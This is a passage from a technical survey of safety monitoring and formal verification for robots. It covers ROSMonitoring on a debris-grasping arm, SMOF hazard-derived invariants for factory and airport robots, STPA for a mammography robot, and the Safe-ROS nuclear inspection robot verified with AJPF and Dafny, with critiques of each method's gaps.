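Farrell and colleagues monitored eight of the 20 requirements. They ran the monitors on log files after each trial, so the monitors could detect violations but not prevent them. The simulation had a 500-kilogram service vehicle and a 9-kilogram rocket motor in weightless conditions. The physical test bed had two industrial robot arms. One carried the gripper, and the other held the target and can move as a weightless object would when pushed.

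All the monitored requirements held in simulation, but two failed on the physical hardware:

- The arm did not pull the target the required 0.3 to 0.5 metres, because its safety mode enforced a shorter range. The team lowered the minimum to 0.2 metres.
- The gripper did not always apply 180 newtons, which was the most it could produce. The team changed the requirement to a range of 100 to 180 newtons, based on experiments.

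The monitors exposed two requirements that did not suit the machine, and the system met the revised versions. This is weaker evidence than meeting the original requirements would have been, because the team relaxed the limits after seeing what the hardware could do. Somebody still has to show that the new limits are adequate in orbit. The target in these trials had no initial motion, and a grip of 100 newtons might hold such a target in a laboratory but lose one that is tumbling.

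The team also injected a single fault, reducing the grip to 40 newtons, and the target slipped out of the gripper during the pull. The monitors for gripping force and pulling distance detected the fault about 134 seconds after the system first registered the grasp. The team injected no faults for the other six monitors to detect, and one trial cannot show how often a monitor would miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

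The next event in the log after the low force reading recorded that the gripper no longer held the target. A monitor running during the trial would have had only the interval between those two events to respond.

### Rejecting a goal before the robot starts

Farrell and colleagues planned to run their monitors live and make the system respond to them. However, much of a robot's behaviour does not pass through simple channels. ROS programs also use services, in which one program sends a request and another replies. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) extended the framework to cover services.

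ROS 2 uses actions for tasks that take time, such as driving to a destination. A client sends a goal, and a server accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. The client can also cancel the goal. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extended the framework to actions. Each action uses three services and two channels, and the monitor links the messages that belong to the same goal.

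When a monitor blocks a forbidden goal, it sends the client a rejection, so that the client isn't left waiting for a reply, and never forwards the request to the server. If the server has already accepted the goal, the monitor must send it a cancel request. Suppressing the progress reports would only hide the robot's actions from the client without stopping them.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested this on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. Nav2 controls the driving and a separate package, MoveIt 2, plans the arm's movements, but neither has complete knowledge of what the other is doing. The monitor enforced three rules:

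- G (drive_request → (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carrying))
- G (arm_request → ¬driving)
- G (gripper_open_request → ¬driving)

In one trial, the robot picked up a box and began a five-metre drive. After two metres, it received a request to open the gripper. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box. With the monitor, it rejected the request and kept driving with the box in its gripper. In the other trial, the monitor prevented the arm from unfolding during a drive. Neither trial included a request to drive with the arm extended, so the monitor never had to enforce the first rule.

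The rules can also let the arm unfold while the robot is driving. Suppose the arm accepts a request to unfold while the robot is parked, and a request to drive arrives before the arm has noticeably moved. The rules allow the first request because the robot isn't driving, and the second because the arm still appears to be stowed. All three formulas remain true as the arm unfolds. As with the deadlock in Remote Agent, the danger depends on the order of events, and a model checker could look for it before anyone deployed the monitor.

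A monitor of this kind could improve the check on the debris arm by intercepting the command to close the gripper and rejecting it unless the gripper was already near the best grasp pose. It would check the same requirement, but before the fingers closed.

### Predicting a violation from a model

Another way to get an earlier verdict is to rule out futures that the robot's design does not allow. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) applies this idea to a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover measures the radiation at a series of waypoints. If a reading is orange or red, the rover must return to the entrance and abort the mission.

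The rover's monitor first checks each event against a model of the rover and rejects any event the model does not allow. It then considers only the continuations the model still allows. After a red reading, all of these end in an aborted mission, so the property F mission_complete is already false. In one run, the monitor reached this verdict at event 9, two events before the mission was aborted. In a normal run, eight events before the mission ended, it established that the rover would visit every waypoint, as required.

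The model also makes it possible to decide a property that an ordinary monitor cannot:

G ((red ∨ orange) → F abort)

This rule has the same form as the rule about grasping and releasing, and no finite trace can show whether it holds without a model. The monitor that used the model returned "true" one event before the rover aborted.

Such a prediction is only as reliable as the model. If the rover's wheels jam on the way back to the entrance, the monitor will already have predicted an abort that never happens. The first stage raises no alarm either, because it only checks whether the events that occur are forbidden, and the rover has stopped sending events.

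Prediction also takes more computing time as the model grows. Monitoring took 1.84 milliseconds per event for the rover. For an artificial model with 200 densely connected states, it took at least 0.7 seconds per event, after about six and a half minutes of preparation.

### Missing information and late alarms

A monitor receives only the messages that programs publish. On the physical test bed, the gripper's software estimated the gripping force from the current in its motor. If friction in the mechanism absorbed part of the force, the fingers could hold the target too weakly while the estimate looked normal, and the monitor would accept it. Farrell and colleagues' 2026 workshop report describes another project that used ROSMonitoring to check the distance between an overhead robot and a worker in a simulated warehouse. In a real warehouse, the monitor would depend on sensors to locate the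 worker.

A monitor can produce a wrong result from an accurate reading if the reading and the requirement use different units. One log entry in the debris experiment records the pulling distance as approximately 0.301, without a unit. The 2022 paper gives the required range in metres in its list of requirements but in centimetres in its discussion. A monitor compares only the numbers, so it would treat 0.3 metres and 0.3 centimetres as the same distance.

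Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a message reporting that the gripper is far from the target is sent before the fingers close but reaches the monitor afterwards. The monitor for the capture requirement would then report a violation that never happened. Saadat and colleagues put messages back in order, but holding messages until earlier ones arrive adds delay and can cause a deadlock.

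Monitoring adds some delay. Ferrando and colleagues measured it with ten programs that exchanged messages. When each program published 100 messages a second, the delay was under a millisecond. At 500 messages a second, messages queued up, delays could reach several seconds, and a single monitor made the system almost four times slower. Giving each channel its own monitor reduced the slowdown to about 9 per cent. Queuing can also delay warnings, and at its usual speed the gauge robot would travel 2.1 metres in three seconds.

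Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured about 5 to 8 milliseconds of added time per action with one client and one server. The median slowdown across their tests was 6.5 times, but the test actions only computed short number sequences. A few milliseconds matter little for a one-minute drive, though they could matter in a fast control loop.

Even a prompt alarm may come too late for a safe response. If the debris arm starts to lose its grip during the pull, squeezing harder may push the nozzle out of the fingers, while letting go leaves a moving rocket stage close to the vehicle. A useful alarm would have to sound while the grip was still firm. To set its threshold, engineers would need to know the force at which the target begins to slip, how quickly the grip can weaken and how long the arm takes to respond.

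## Deriving a robot's safety rules from a hazard analysis with SMOF

SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework, starts from what could go wrong, whereas the team that monitored the debris arm started from requirements about what the arm should do. LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory that also produced the 2017 survey of safety-critical robots, developed it. An analyst lists hazards and rewrites some of them as formal conditions, and a program then works out when and how a monitor should intervene. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) presents the complete method, and *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes where it worked and failed on two industrial robots.

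A SMOF monitor acts on the robot, for instance by braking. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* (2014) argues for a separate monitor because an autonomous robot's software is too complex for developers to remove every fault. The monitor therefore has its own sensors, computer and means of intervening. Machin and colleagues assume that all of these work perfectly. Other engineers must ensure this through redundancy and conventional verification.

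### Guide words and deviations

The hazard analysis adapts HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the 1970s that is common in the process industries. The analyst combines a parameter of the process with a guide word and asks what the combination would mean. In a chemical plant, "temperature" with "more" means the temperature is too high, and "flow" with "reverse" means product is flowing backwards. The analyst then looks for causes, consequences and safeguards.

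A robot that works with people has no obvious equivalent of temperature or flow. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) takes the parameters from the Unified Modeling Language (UML) diagrams that software engineers often draw early in a project. Some diagrams list the robot's tasks and the conditions each task depends on. Others show the sequence of messages and physical contacts between person and robot, or the robot's operating modes.

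One of Guiochet's examples is a robotic walker that helps patients stand up. Before it starts, its battery must hold enough charge to finish the movement and to help the patient sit down again. Under the guide word "no", the charge is too low but the robot starts anyway, stops partway, and the patient may fall. The recommendation is to calculate the worst-case power consumption in advance and use the lowest plausible estimate of the charge. Under "other than", the charge is sufficient but the robot estimates it as too low and does not start, which confuses the patient but does no harm.

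Guiochet rates the severity of the worst outcome, so a fall counts as severe even though the patient would most likely drop back onto the seat. Analysts can also estimate how likely each deviation is, but he says this information is usually too complex or impossible to obtain. The list therefore ranks harms by severity and gives little information about risk.

A task with nine conditions and six guide words gives 54 deviations. For a KUKA factory robot with an arm on a mobile base, the analyst considered 2,520 deviations, found a meaningful interpretation for 152 of them and identified 28 hazards, all in less than half a month. For the walker, the method found all six hazards that an earlier expert workshop had identified, plus ten more, including the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is a good result compared with one workshop, but it can't show how many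 hazards both analyses missed.

### From a hazard to a safety invariant

A safety invariant is a condition on quantities the monitor can observe, written so that violating it represents the hazard. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) shows two lines of the KUKA robot's table, one of which is easier to turn into an invariant than the other.

In one scenario, the robot plans an arm movement that tilts the box it is holding, and parts fall on someone. The monitor can measure the angle of the gripper, so the invariant is that a gripped box must not tilt beyond a set angle. In the other scenario, the robot presents its gripper later than intended, the user has stopped paying attention, and the gripper hits them. The analyst rated this more severe than the falling parts, but a monitor cannot easily measure attention. An engineer would have to use something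 observable instead, such as the distance between the gripper and the person.

Masson says nobody has yet defined a method for this step, which depends on the analyst's expertise. The formal part of SMOF begins only after this step.

### A fast base and an extended arm

Another of the KUKA robot's invariants forbids the arm from extending beyond the base while the base is moving at or above a maximum speed. Masson leaves the speeds as symbols, but suppose the maximum is 0.5 metres per second, the base can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the monitor reads the speed every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.05 seconds to act. A speed just below the warning threshold can rise by 0.1 metres per second before the next reading and by another 0.05 before the brakes act. The threshold must therefore be 0.15 metres per second below the maximum, at 0.35.

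The monitor needs only two variables, the speed band and whether the arm is extended. They give six states:

| Base speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 m/s | Safe | Safe |
| 0.35 m/s to just under 0.5 m/s | Warning | Warning |
| 0.5 m/s or more | Warning | Catastrophic |

A catastrophic state violates the invariant, and SMOF treats it as irreversible. A warning state is one step away from a catastrophic state. The state with the arm folded and the base moving at 0.4 metres per second is a warning state because the base could speed up and the arm could extend in the same step.

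The engineer describes each intervention by its effect and by the conditions under which it works. Braking keeps the speed from rising into the next band only if the previous reading was below 0.35, because at 0.49, for example, braking could come too late.

With brakes alone, the monitor can brake whenever the speed reaches 0.35 metres per second. This is safe, but the robot can never travel at 0.5 metres per second or more, which the invariant allows when the arm is folded. SMOF rejects this solution because the monitor must leave the robot able to do its work, a property called permissiveness.

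Masson therefore describes a second intervention, which blocks a folded arm from extending. SMOF then finds exactly one strategy, its term for a set of rules that protects an invariant:

- if the arm is extended and the speed is in the warning band, brake;
- if the arm is folded and the speed is 0.35 or more, block the arm.

The base can now drive at 1 metre per second with its arm folded. The monitor blocks the arm from extending until the base slows to below 0.35 metres per second. The block has to start at 0.35 rather than 0.5 because the arm could otherwise extend at 0.49, when the brakes might act too late.

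The model includes a margin for speed but assumes that blocking the arm takes effect immediately. A real arm already swinging outwards needs some distance to stop, so the engineers would have to add a margin for the arm too.

### Searching for rules that leave the robot able to work

SMOF expresses both requirements in computation tree logic, or CTL, which can describe what remains possible as well as what always happens. AG φ means that φ is true in every state the system can reach. EF φ means that at least one path leads to a state where φ is true. The safety requirement is

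AG ¬catastrophic

and the permissiveness requirement, for every non-catastrophic state s, is

AG EF s

The second formula requires that the robot can reach s from every state it can get into. LTL cannot express this because an LTL formula has to hold on every run, and this property needs only one path to s from each of those states.

In each warning state, the monitor can use neither intervention, either one, or both, so three warning states give up to 64 possible strategies (4 × 4 × 4). SMOF builds these one warning state at a time, tests them with the model checker NuSMV, and abandons a partial strategy when the checks show that extending it is pointless.

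Sometimes no strategy passes. For an airport robot that must stay out of prohibited zones, the only available intervention was a full stop. Stopping near a zone is safe, but the robot can't then drive away, so AG EF s fails. Under SMOF's weaker requirement, EF s, the robot only has to be able to reach each state from its starting point. The full stop satisfies this, but a person then has to move the robot and restart it. Masson points out that a strategy that passes the weaker test may leave the robot unable to return to one state or to nearly all of them, and SMOF's output doesn't show which.

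The default requirement can also be stricter than necessary for the robot's job. If the KUKA robot never needs to drive fast, braking alone is enough, and its makers don't have to build a reliable arm lock. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* (2018) therefore bases the requirement on the robot's actual tasks. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, the default is often the reason SMOF finds no solution.

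SMOF at first found no safe strategy for the tilted box, because the monitor could stop the arm from rotating but could not prevent the gripper from closing on a box when it was already tilted. The team first weakened the invariant to allow tilting in the storage area, after the industrial partner said that parts would fall only a short way there. In another version, they gave the monitor a way to lock the gripper open, and SMOF found a strategy for the original invariant.

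A wider choice of interventions also matters for safety, because cutting the power to a robot that is crushing someone against an object can leave that person trapped. Masson cites Malm and colleagues, who found that most accidents between people and robots involve this kind of crushing.

SMOF handles each invariant separately, so two strategies may conflict, for example if one brakes the robot while another accelerates it. Engineers list the interventions that must never coincide, and NuSMV checks whether any of them do in the combined model. It also rechecks permissiveness, since one strategy may block a state that another allows.

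### How many hazards became monitor rules

For the KUKA robot, the 28 hazards led to 13 invariants, and the monitor could handle seven of them. Masson's summary doesn't explain why the monitor couldn't handle the other six. LAAS-CNRS also applied SMOF to a livestock-feeding robot made by Kuhn, but its summary gives no counts for that robot.

The airport robot, made by the French company Sterela, has the fullest record. It drives along runways at night and measures the brightness of the lights with a sensor that sticks out to one side. LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* gives a maximum speed of 1.4 metres per second, with the sensor passing 15 to 20 centimetres above the lights. The operator supervises from the end of the runway using a tablet and can't see the robot. The analysts considered 1,623 deviations, interpreted 226, and found 97 that could do harm. These came down to ten hazards:

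| Hazard | What deals with it |
|---|---|
| Runway open to planes | Operating rule |
| Not enough battery charge | Operating rule |
| Lights not checked correctly | Operating rule |
| Operator unavailable | Operating rule |
| Robot falls during loading or unloading | Operating rule |
| Debris left on the runway | Mechanical design |
| Dangerous speed | Monitor |
| Impossible to clear the runway | Monitor |
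| Robot enters a prohibited zone | Monitor |
| Robot hits an obstacle | Monitor |

The monitor covers four of the ten, and five of the others depend on people following procedures. For instance, the control tower must confirm which runway the robot will check, so that no plane lands there.

One hazard was that the robot might not clear the runway when a plane needed to make an emergency landing. Sterela had planned for the robot to drive itself away, but the analysis showed that this would mean certifying the navigation, battery, sensors and motors. The team decided that the operator should fetch the robot instead, which requires knowing where it is. They assumed that any position the robot transmits is correct, so only a lost connection could hide its location. The final invariant is therefore that the robot must not move when communication is down. This protects an aircraft only if the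 operator can also reach the robot and remove it in time.

Collisions were the hardest to handle, because the robot has to work very close to the lights. The team added a laser scanner to the sensor's support so that the monitor could distinguish low obstacles, such as lights, from high ones, such as people. They also added an intervention that prevents the robot from steering towards the lights. In a first model, which represented one obstacle as a point, SMOF found 16 warning states and one acceptable strategy, in which the robot stops for a high obstacle and restricts its steering for a low one.

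The most complex case was a more realistic model with several obstacles of different sizes. It had 94 warning states and two interventions, which allowed up to about 4 × 10⁵⁶ possible strategies. The more thorough search could not finish in a realistic time, and a faster search that skips possible solutions found none. Masson then adapted the strategy from the first model by hand, and SMOF verified with NuSMV that it was safe and permissive.

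That rule also depends on the operating rule that no vehicles may be on the runway while the robot is working. Because of this, the stopping distance allows for pedestrians moving at about 5 kilometres per hour. If a van drives onto the runway anyway, the robot may start to brake too late.

### Unsafe control actions in a mammography robot

STPA, the hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions, starts by modelling who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback they receive. For each action, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, take it in the wrong circumstances, take it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. The analyst then looks for causes of these errors, such as an unclear display, and writes constraints to prevent them. STPA can reveal possible accidents in which every component works as designed.

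*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that supports patients who can't hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold the patient themselves because of the radiation. The team drew the procedure as a diagram of eight steps, with help from radiographers, roboticists and people with limited mobility. For each step they listed what the radiographer or the patient might do wrong. For example, the radiographer might trigger the X-ray before checking that the patient is stable, or the patient might move before the arms have returned to a safe position. The team also identified seven errors that could occur at any step, such as trusting the automation too much.

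The analysis led to new requirements, including a waiting period after every change of posture and a new check after every interruption. The team also used SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP with five guide words, to look for technical and procedural faults. One of the resulting changes was to the requirement that the robot respond to the radiographer within a second. The robot must now wait until the patient is ready and the posture is valid, and then respond within a second. Read literally, the new rule would also delay the response to a stop command, so the separate requirement for an immediate stop has to take priority.

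Guiochet criticizes STPA for not modeling scenarios and for treating users as "controllers", which he says is unclear when the subject is people interacting with a robot. Stefanakos and colleagues largely avoid the first problem by tying each unsafe action to a step in their diagram. Their results also suggest an answer to the second, because separating the radiographer's errors from the patient's led to different remedies for each. But they used STPA only for human errors, so the study cannot show whether STPA would find more hazards than HAZOP on the same problem. The two analyses did overlap, since both found actions that came too early.

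Some of MammoBot's requirements could become SMOF invariants. A monitor could track how long the patient's posture has been stable and hold the robot's arms still until enough time has passed. It would have much more trouble detecting that a radiographer approved a movement without looking at the safety margins, because the approval looks the same whether or not the radiographer checked them.

### Hazards missing from the list

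A hazard missing from the list gets no rule, and Guiochet says that no single technique finds every hazard. HAZOP-UML deliberately leaves out dangers such as electrocution and explosion, which machine standards cover. Its diagrams also don't represent conditions such as light level, which can change a deviation's consequences. STPA also cannot guarantee a complete model, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world.

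Better proofs about the monitor do not remove this limit. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor for people and robots working together, written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about, so no programmer has to translate a verified model into code. The proofs establish that the monitor prevents unsafe continuation and intervenes no more than necessary, a guarantee similar in purpose to permissiveness. But they still rely on the monitor's risk assessment and policy to define what is unsafe.

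A safety rule can also fail to prevent a hazard that is on the list. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley failed to detect a toddler who had fallen to the ground, and drove into the child. The airport robot's hazard list includes collisions, but its model assumes that low obstacles never move, because otherwise no safe strategy would let the robot approach the lights. The team added that assumption when they built the model, after the hazard analysis. If someone were lying below the upper scanner's beam on the sensor's side of the robot, the monitor would treat them as a light and let the robot keep driving. If they then sat up, the scanner would detect them and the monitor would order a full stop, but the robot might already be too close to stop in time.

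## A nuclear inspection robot with a verified safety agent

SMOF derives the rules for a safety monitor but assumes that the monitor works perfectly. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) set out to verify a monitor's own program. Their robot is a small four-wheeled vehicle that inspects rooms containing radioactive material, and the monitor must stop it when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. They wrote the monitor as an agent, a program that makes decisions from explicit rules.

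### Beliefs, plans and a model checker for agents

The monitor is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. A belief is a stored statement about the world, such as "there is an obstacle", and may be wrong. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the agent is pursuing. The programmer writes plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. The agent is written in Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for programs intended to be verified.

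In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives the example of an agent with two plans: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is one. Other software turns the sensor readings into these beliefs, so there are only four situations to check: an obstacle, a path, both or neither. The property to verify is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. If the programmer has given the path plan priority, the agent violates this property when it holds both beliefs. Dennis says that wrong priorities when several things happen at once are typical of the errors the method finds.

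To check such agents, researchers use AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), an extension of Java PathFinder, the tool that reproduced Remote Agent's deadlock. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that AJPF examines the code the agent will run, so it needs no hand-written model of the agent. It does this in advance, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

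AJPF adds several operators to linear temporal logic. B p means that the agent believes p, and A p means that the agent has taken action p. These operators distinguish an agent that believes the robot has stopped from one that has given the command to stop.

### Rules of the air

Webster, Fisher and colleagues used these tools in 2011 to check a pilotless aircraft against the UK's Rules of the Air. They first modelled a basic control system in PROMELA and checked it with SPIN, then wrote a more advanced one in Gwendolen and checked it with AJPF.

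*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) quotes two of the rules. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise, and it may not taxi on the apron or manoeuvring area without permission. The first could be written for AJPF as

G ((B near_aerodrome ∧ ¬B told_otherwise) → ¬A turn_right)

The regulations are about 15,000 words long and some passages are ambiguous, so formalising all of them would be impractical. Webster and colleagues checked only a small subset. A follow-up, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), gives 23 properties based on the rules and adds flight simulation. The simulation matters because an agent can correctly order a left turn that the aircraft then fails to complete.

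### Replacing the world with random beliefs

AJPF can check only Java programs, so engineers must replace the sensors, the other software and the physical world with a Java program that supplies the agent's beliefs. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) recommends listing every belief that comes from outside the agent and affects its behaviour, then supplying them at random so that the model checker explores every combination.

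This method makes very few assumptions about the world, so many reasonable properties fail. In the manual's example of a car, AJPF cannot show that the car ever reaches the speed limit after accelerating, because the random beliefs have no connection to the agent's actions. The engineer has to add the connection to the property as an assumption: if accelerating always eventually leads the agent to believe it is at the speed limit, the agent eventually finishes its task.

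Random beliefs also slow the search. Dennis reports that checking one property of a cruise-control agent took 32 minutes and 17 seconds and covered 4,906 states. Assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once reduced the search to 1,677 states and 8 minutes and 22 seconds. In a simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, a runtime monitor detected that the first assumption was false.

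### A navigation system, an agent and an interceptor

Safe-ROS consists mainly of a control system that drives the robot and a safety system that can stop it. Benjumea and colleagues tested it on an AgileX Scout Mini, a commercial robot with a laser scanner.

The control system uses standard packages from the first generation of ROS. One program flattens the scanner's 3D points into a 2D scan. Others use the scan to estimate the robot's movement, locate it on a stored map and plan a route. The planner uses the dynamic window algorithm, which Mitsch and colleagues took as the starting point for their collision-avoidance proofs, but nobody has verified this implementation. Benjumea and colleagues say sensor noise, localisation errors or unexpected conditions can occasionally make the system choose an unsafe movement.

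The safety system contains one safety instrumented function. Engineers in the nuclear, chemical and oil industries use this term for a function that takes a specific action under set conditions to prevent or limit a hazardous event. Here the function is a Gwendolen agent with a single plan. When the agent receives the belief "too_close", it carries out the action "stop_moving" and then adds the belief "stopped". A Java program connects the agent to ROS, supplies the belief "too_close" when the smallest distance in the scan is below 0.05 metres, and sends the stop signal.

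A third program, the interceptor, sits between the navigation system and the motors. It normally forwards every velocity command, but after a stop signal it sends zero velocity instead. The arrangement resembles Simplex, with standing still as the fallback.

### From "immediately" to "eventually"

An earlier hazard analysis had produced the requirement that the robot keep a safe distance from obstacles. Benjumea and colleagues made it more specific: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately. They entered this in FRET and obtained the formula

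G (too_close → F stopped)

In the formula, "immediately" has become "eventually" because AJPF cannot express deadlines and lacks even an operator for "at the next step". An agent that waits an hour before stopping the robot therefore satisfies the formula. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave real-time checks for future work.

The version they gave to AJPF concerns beliefs:

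G (B too_close → F B stopped)

This formula doesn't refer to the robot's speed or position. The agent's plan adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the stop signal, without checking a wheel sensor. If the brakes fail, the agent still believes the robot has stopped, so the property holds even if the robot drives into a waste container.

The agent can also keep the belief "stopped" after the robot starts moving again, because the printed agent program has no step that removes it. Unless something else removes the belief, the formula is automatically true for every later obstacle, even if the agent fails to react.

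AJPF could check a more useful property with its operator for actions:

G (B too_close → F A stop_moving)

This would show that the agent gives the command, as in Dennis's example of the agent that tries to stop. Another option is to take "stopped" from the wheel sensors and state the assumption about the brakes openly, in the form that Dennis's manual recommends:

G (A stop_moving → F B stopped) → G (B too_close → F B stopped)

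The part before the main arrow would then need evidence from brake tests.

### Whether the obstacle ever appeared in the check

An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. If the agent never believes that it is too close to an obstacle, the formula holds whatever the agent's program does, even if the program contains no plans.

This may have happened in the AJPF check. The printed test environment starts with an empty set of beliefs and makes one random choice, whether to add "stopped". It never adds "too_close", and the printed agent program has no initial beliefs. The paper's description of the code matches the listing. But the listing is only an excerpt, and another part of the project may supply "too_close". If nothing does, the check shows nothing about how the agent responds to obstacles.

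Following the procedure in Dennis's manual would have avoided the doubt, because "too_close" is the only belief that triggers the agent's plan and so the first one to generate at random. A second run of AJPF could also settle the question, using the property

G ¬B too_close

This property ought to fail, with a counterexample in which an obstacle appears. If it passed, the original result would be empty.

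Another default setting in AJPF could still leave some situations unchecked. The test environment normally supplies new beliefs only after the agent acts. This is a reasonable simplification for an agent that acts often, but the Safe-ROS agent does nothing until an obstacle appears. If the first set of beliefs contained no obstacle, none could appear later in that run. This probably matters little for an agent with a single plan, but verification could miss errors in an agent that had to handle several events in different orders.

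### What the three Dafny proofs cover

Benjumea and colleagues also verified a model of the interceptor. The real program is in Python, so they rewrote its central logic in Dafny, the language used for the debris-grasping arm. Dafny proved three things automatically:

- when the interceptor starts, no stop is in force;
- when a message arrives from the agent, the interceptor records whether it requests a stop;
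- when a velocity command arrives, the interceptor outputs zero if a stop is in force and otherwise forwards the command unchanged.

The problem with the missing belief does not affect these proofs, because they cover both values of the stop request and every velocity command in the model. If a programmer reversed the condition, so that the robot stopped only when the way was clear, the proofs would reveal the error, provided the Dafny model contained the same mistake as the Python program.

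The third proof is weaker than the property Benjumea and colleagues state in words. That property requires the interceptor to replace "current and new" velocity commands after a stop request. In the Dafny model, the stop request just changes a stored value, and the interceptor sends zero velocity only when the next command arrives from the navigation system. At 20 commands a second, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second could travel another 2.5 centimetres before then. If the navigation system crashed and sent no more commands, the interceptor in the model would never send zero velocity. The motors would continue with the last command until they timed out, if they have a timeout.

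How a stop ends is also unclear. Benjumea and colleagues write that the interceptor resumes forwarding commands when no new stop signals arrive. In the Dafny model, a stop lasts until the agent sends "false", but the printed agent code only sends "true". The Python program may use a timer, but if so, the proof doesn't cover the rule that lets the robot move again. That rule could be dangerous if the agent sends only one signal, when it first detects a wall. If the timer runs out while the robot is still facing the wall, the interceptor will forward the next command to drive into it.

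The model also simplifies the commands. It represents a velocity as three whole numbers, whereas a ROS velocity message has six decimal numbers, three for linear movement and three for rotation. This is probably harmless, but the proof could not reveal a mistake in the Python code that would stop the robot from driving forward but leave it spinning.

### Why five centimetres may be too little

Suppose the robot travels at 0.5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Even if the brakes act the instant the obstacle is 5 centimetres away, the robot needs

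0.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.0625 metres

or 6.25 centimetres, to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 0.22 metres per second. These figures are only an example, because Benjumea and colleagues do not report the robot's speed or braking, or derive the threshold from them. With this braking, 5 centimetres is enough only up to about 0.45 metres per second.

The robot can't react instantly, because the scanner has to complete its sweep, the scan has to reach the agent over a network, and the stop signal has to travel back to the interceptor and on to the motors. If this takes 0.1 seconds, the robot covers the full 5 centimetres before it begins to brake and hits the obstacle at its original speed. To allow for the delay, the threshold would have to be 11.25 centimetres, or the robot would have to stay below about 0.29 metres per second with the original threshold.

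The scanner's position also matters. If it sits 20 centimetres behind the front edge of the robot, an obstacle touching the front gives a reading of 20 centimetres. The printed code compares the smallest reading directly with 0.05 metres, so the function that extracts this reading, which neither proof covers, would have to subtract the distance to the robot's edge.

### Connecting the results and adding a deadline

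Several things have to happen between the appearance of an obstacle and a safe stop, and each has different evidence behind it.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The obstacle appears in the scan at the right distance | Tests |
| A short distance gives the agent the belief "too_close" | Tests |
| The agent responds to the belief | AJPF, if the belief ever arose in the check, and tests |
| The stop signal reaches the interceptor | Tests |
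| The interceptor replaces commands with zero | Dafny proof about a model, and tests |
| The robot stops before contact | Tests, with no reported stopping distances |

Dennis describes a way to connect such results for a search-and-rescue rover. Each component has a contract with an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output. The researchers used logical rules to show that the contracts together imply a property of the whole rover. They proved the goal-selection agent correct only for particular positions, although its contract covers all positions. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that Safe-ROS has no such argument linking its components.

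Earlier work on vehicle platoons shows how to add deadlines. In a platoon, cars automatically follow a human-driven lead vehicle. Researchers used AJPF to prove that a car never starts to join unless it believes that the leader has agreed. They then built a simplified model of the agents with clocks and checked it with UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems. The check showed that the car behind the gap has made room by the time the joining car receives the leader's agreement. Together, the results show that no car starts to join before there is space.

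A timed model of the inspection robot could include the longest delay at each step. The property could then require the robot to stop within, for example, 0.35 seconds of an obstacle crossing the threshold, allowing 0.1 seconds to react and 0.25 seconds to brake from 0.5 metres per second. Engineers would still have to measure the delays and test the brakes.

### Tests in a simulated waste store and a laboratory

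Benjumea and colleagues tested the whole system on a mission to visit three inspection points and return. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot often came so close to walls or objects that the agent stopped it. They adjusted the planner to keep its routes out of unsafe areas, but the agent still had to intervene several times. They conclude that the safety system is effective and necessary. The interventions are good evidence that this planner needed supervision, though further tuning might have made interventions less frequent.

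In the laboratory, Benjumea and colleagues moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped each time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. These tests cover the connections between components that the proofs leave out. But the researchers do not report the number of trials, and because the result covers only obstacles the robot detected, it does not show how many the robot would miss.

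The two sets of tests are also hard to compare, because the simulation represented a waste store and the physical robot drove in a university laboratory. The University of Manchester's *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026) proposes building a simulation of the laboratory, so that researchers can compare the same task in the simulated and real laboratories. Benjumea and colleagues also plan to inject faults and run larger, statistically designed trials.

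### Sharing a scanner and a computer

A safety system should keep working when the system it supervises fails. In *Nuclear Inspection Case Study*, Taylor and Benjumea cite the UK nuclear regulator's principles, which require safety systems to be physically separate and independent, with enough redundancy to remain reliable. The Safe-ROS prototype does not meet this requirement because the agent and the navigation system share a robot, a scanner and a computer. Benjumea and colleagues attribute this to limited resources and the aim of demonstrating the concept.

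The agent is still partly separate from the navigation system. It runs in Java outside ROS, while the navigation system uses Python and C++, so a bug in one is less likely to affect the other. This does not help if both receive the same bad data. If the program that flattens the 3D points discards an overhanging pipe because it is above the height of the scan, the planner will drive the robot towards the pipe and the agent will not stop it.

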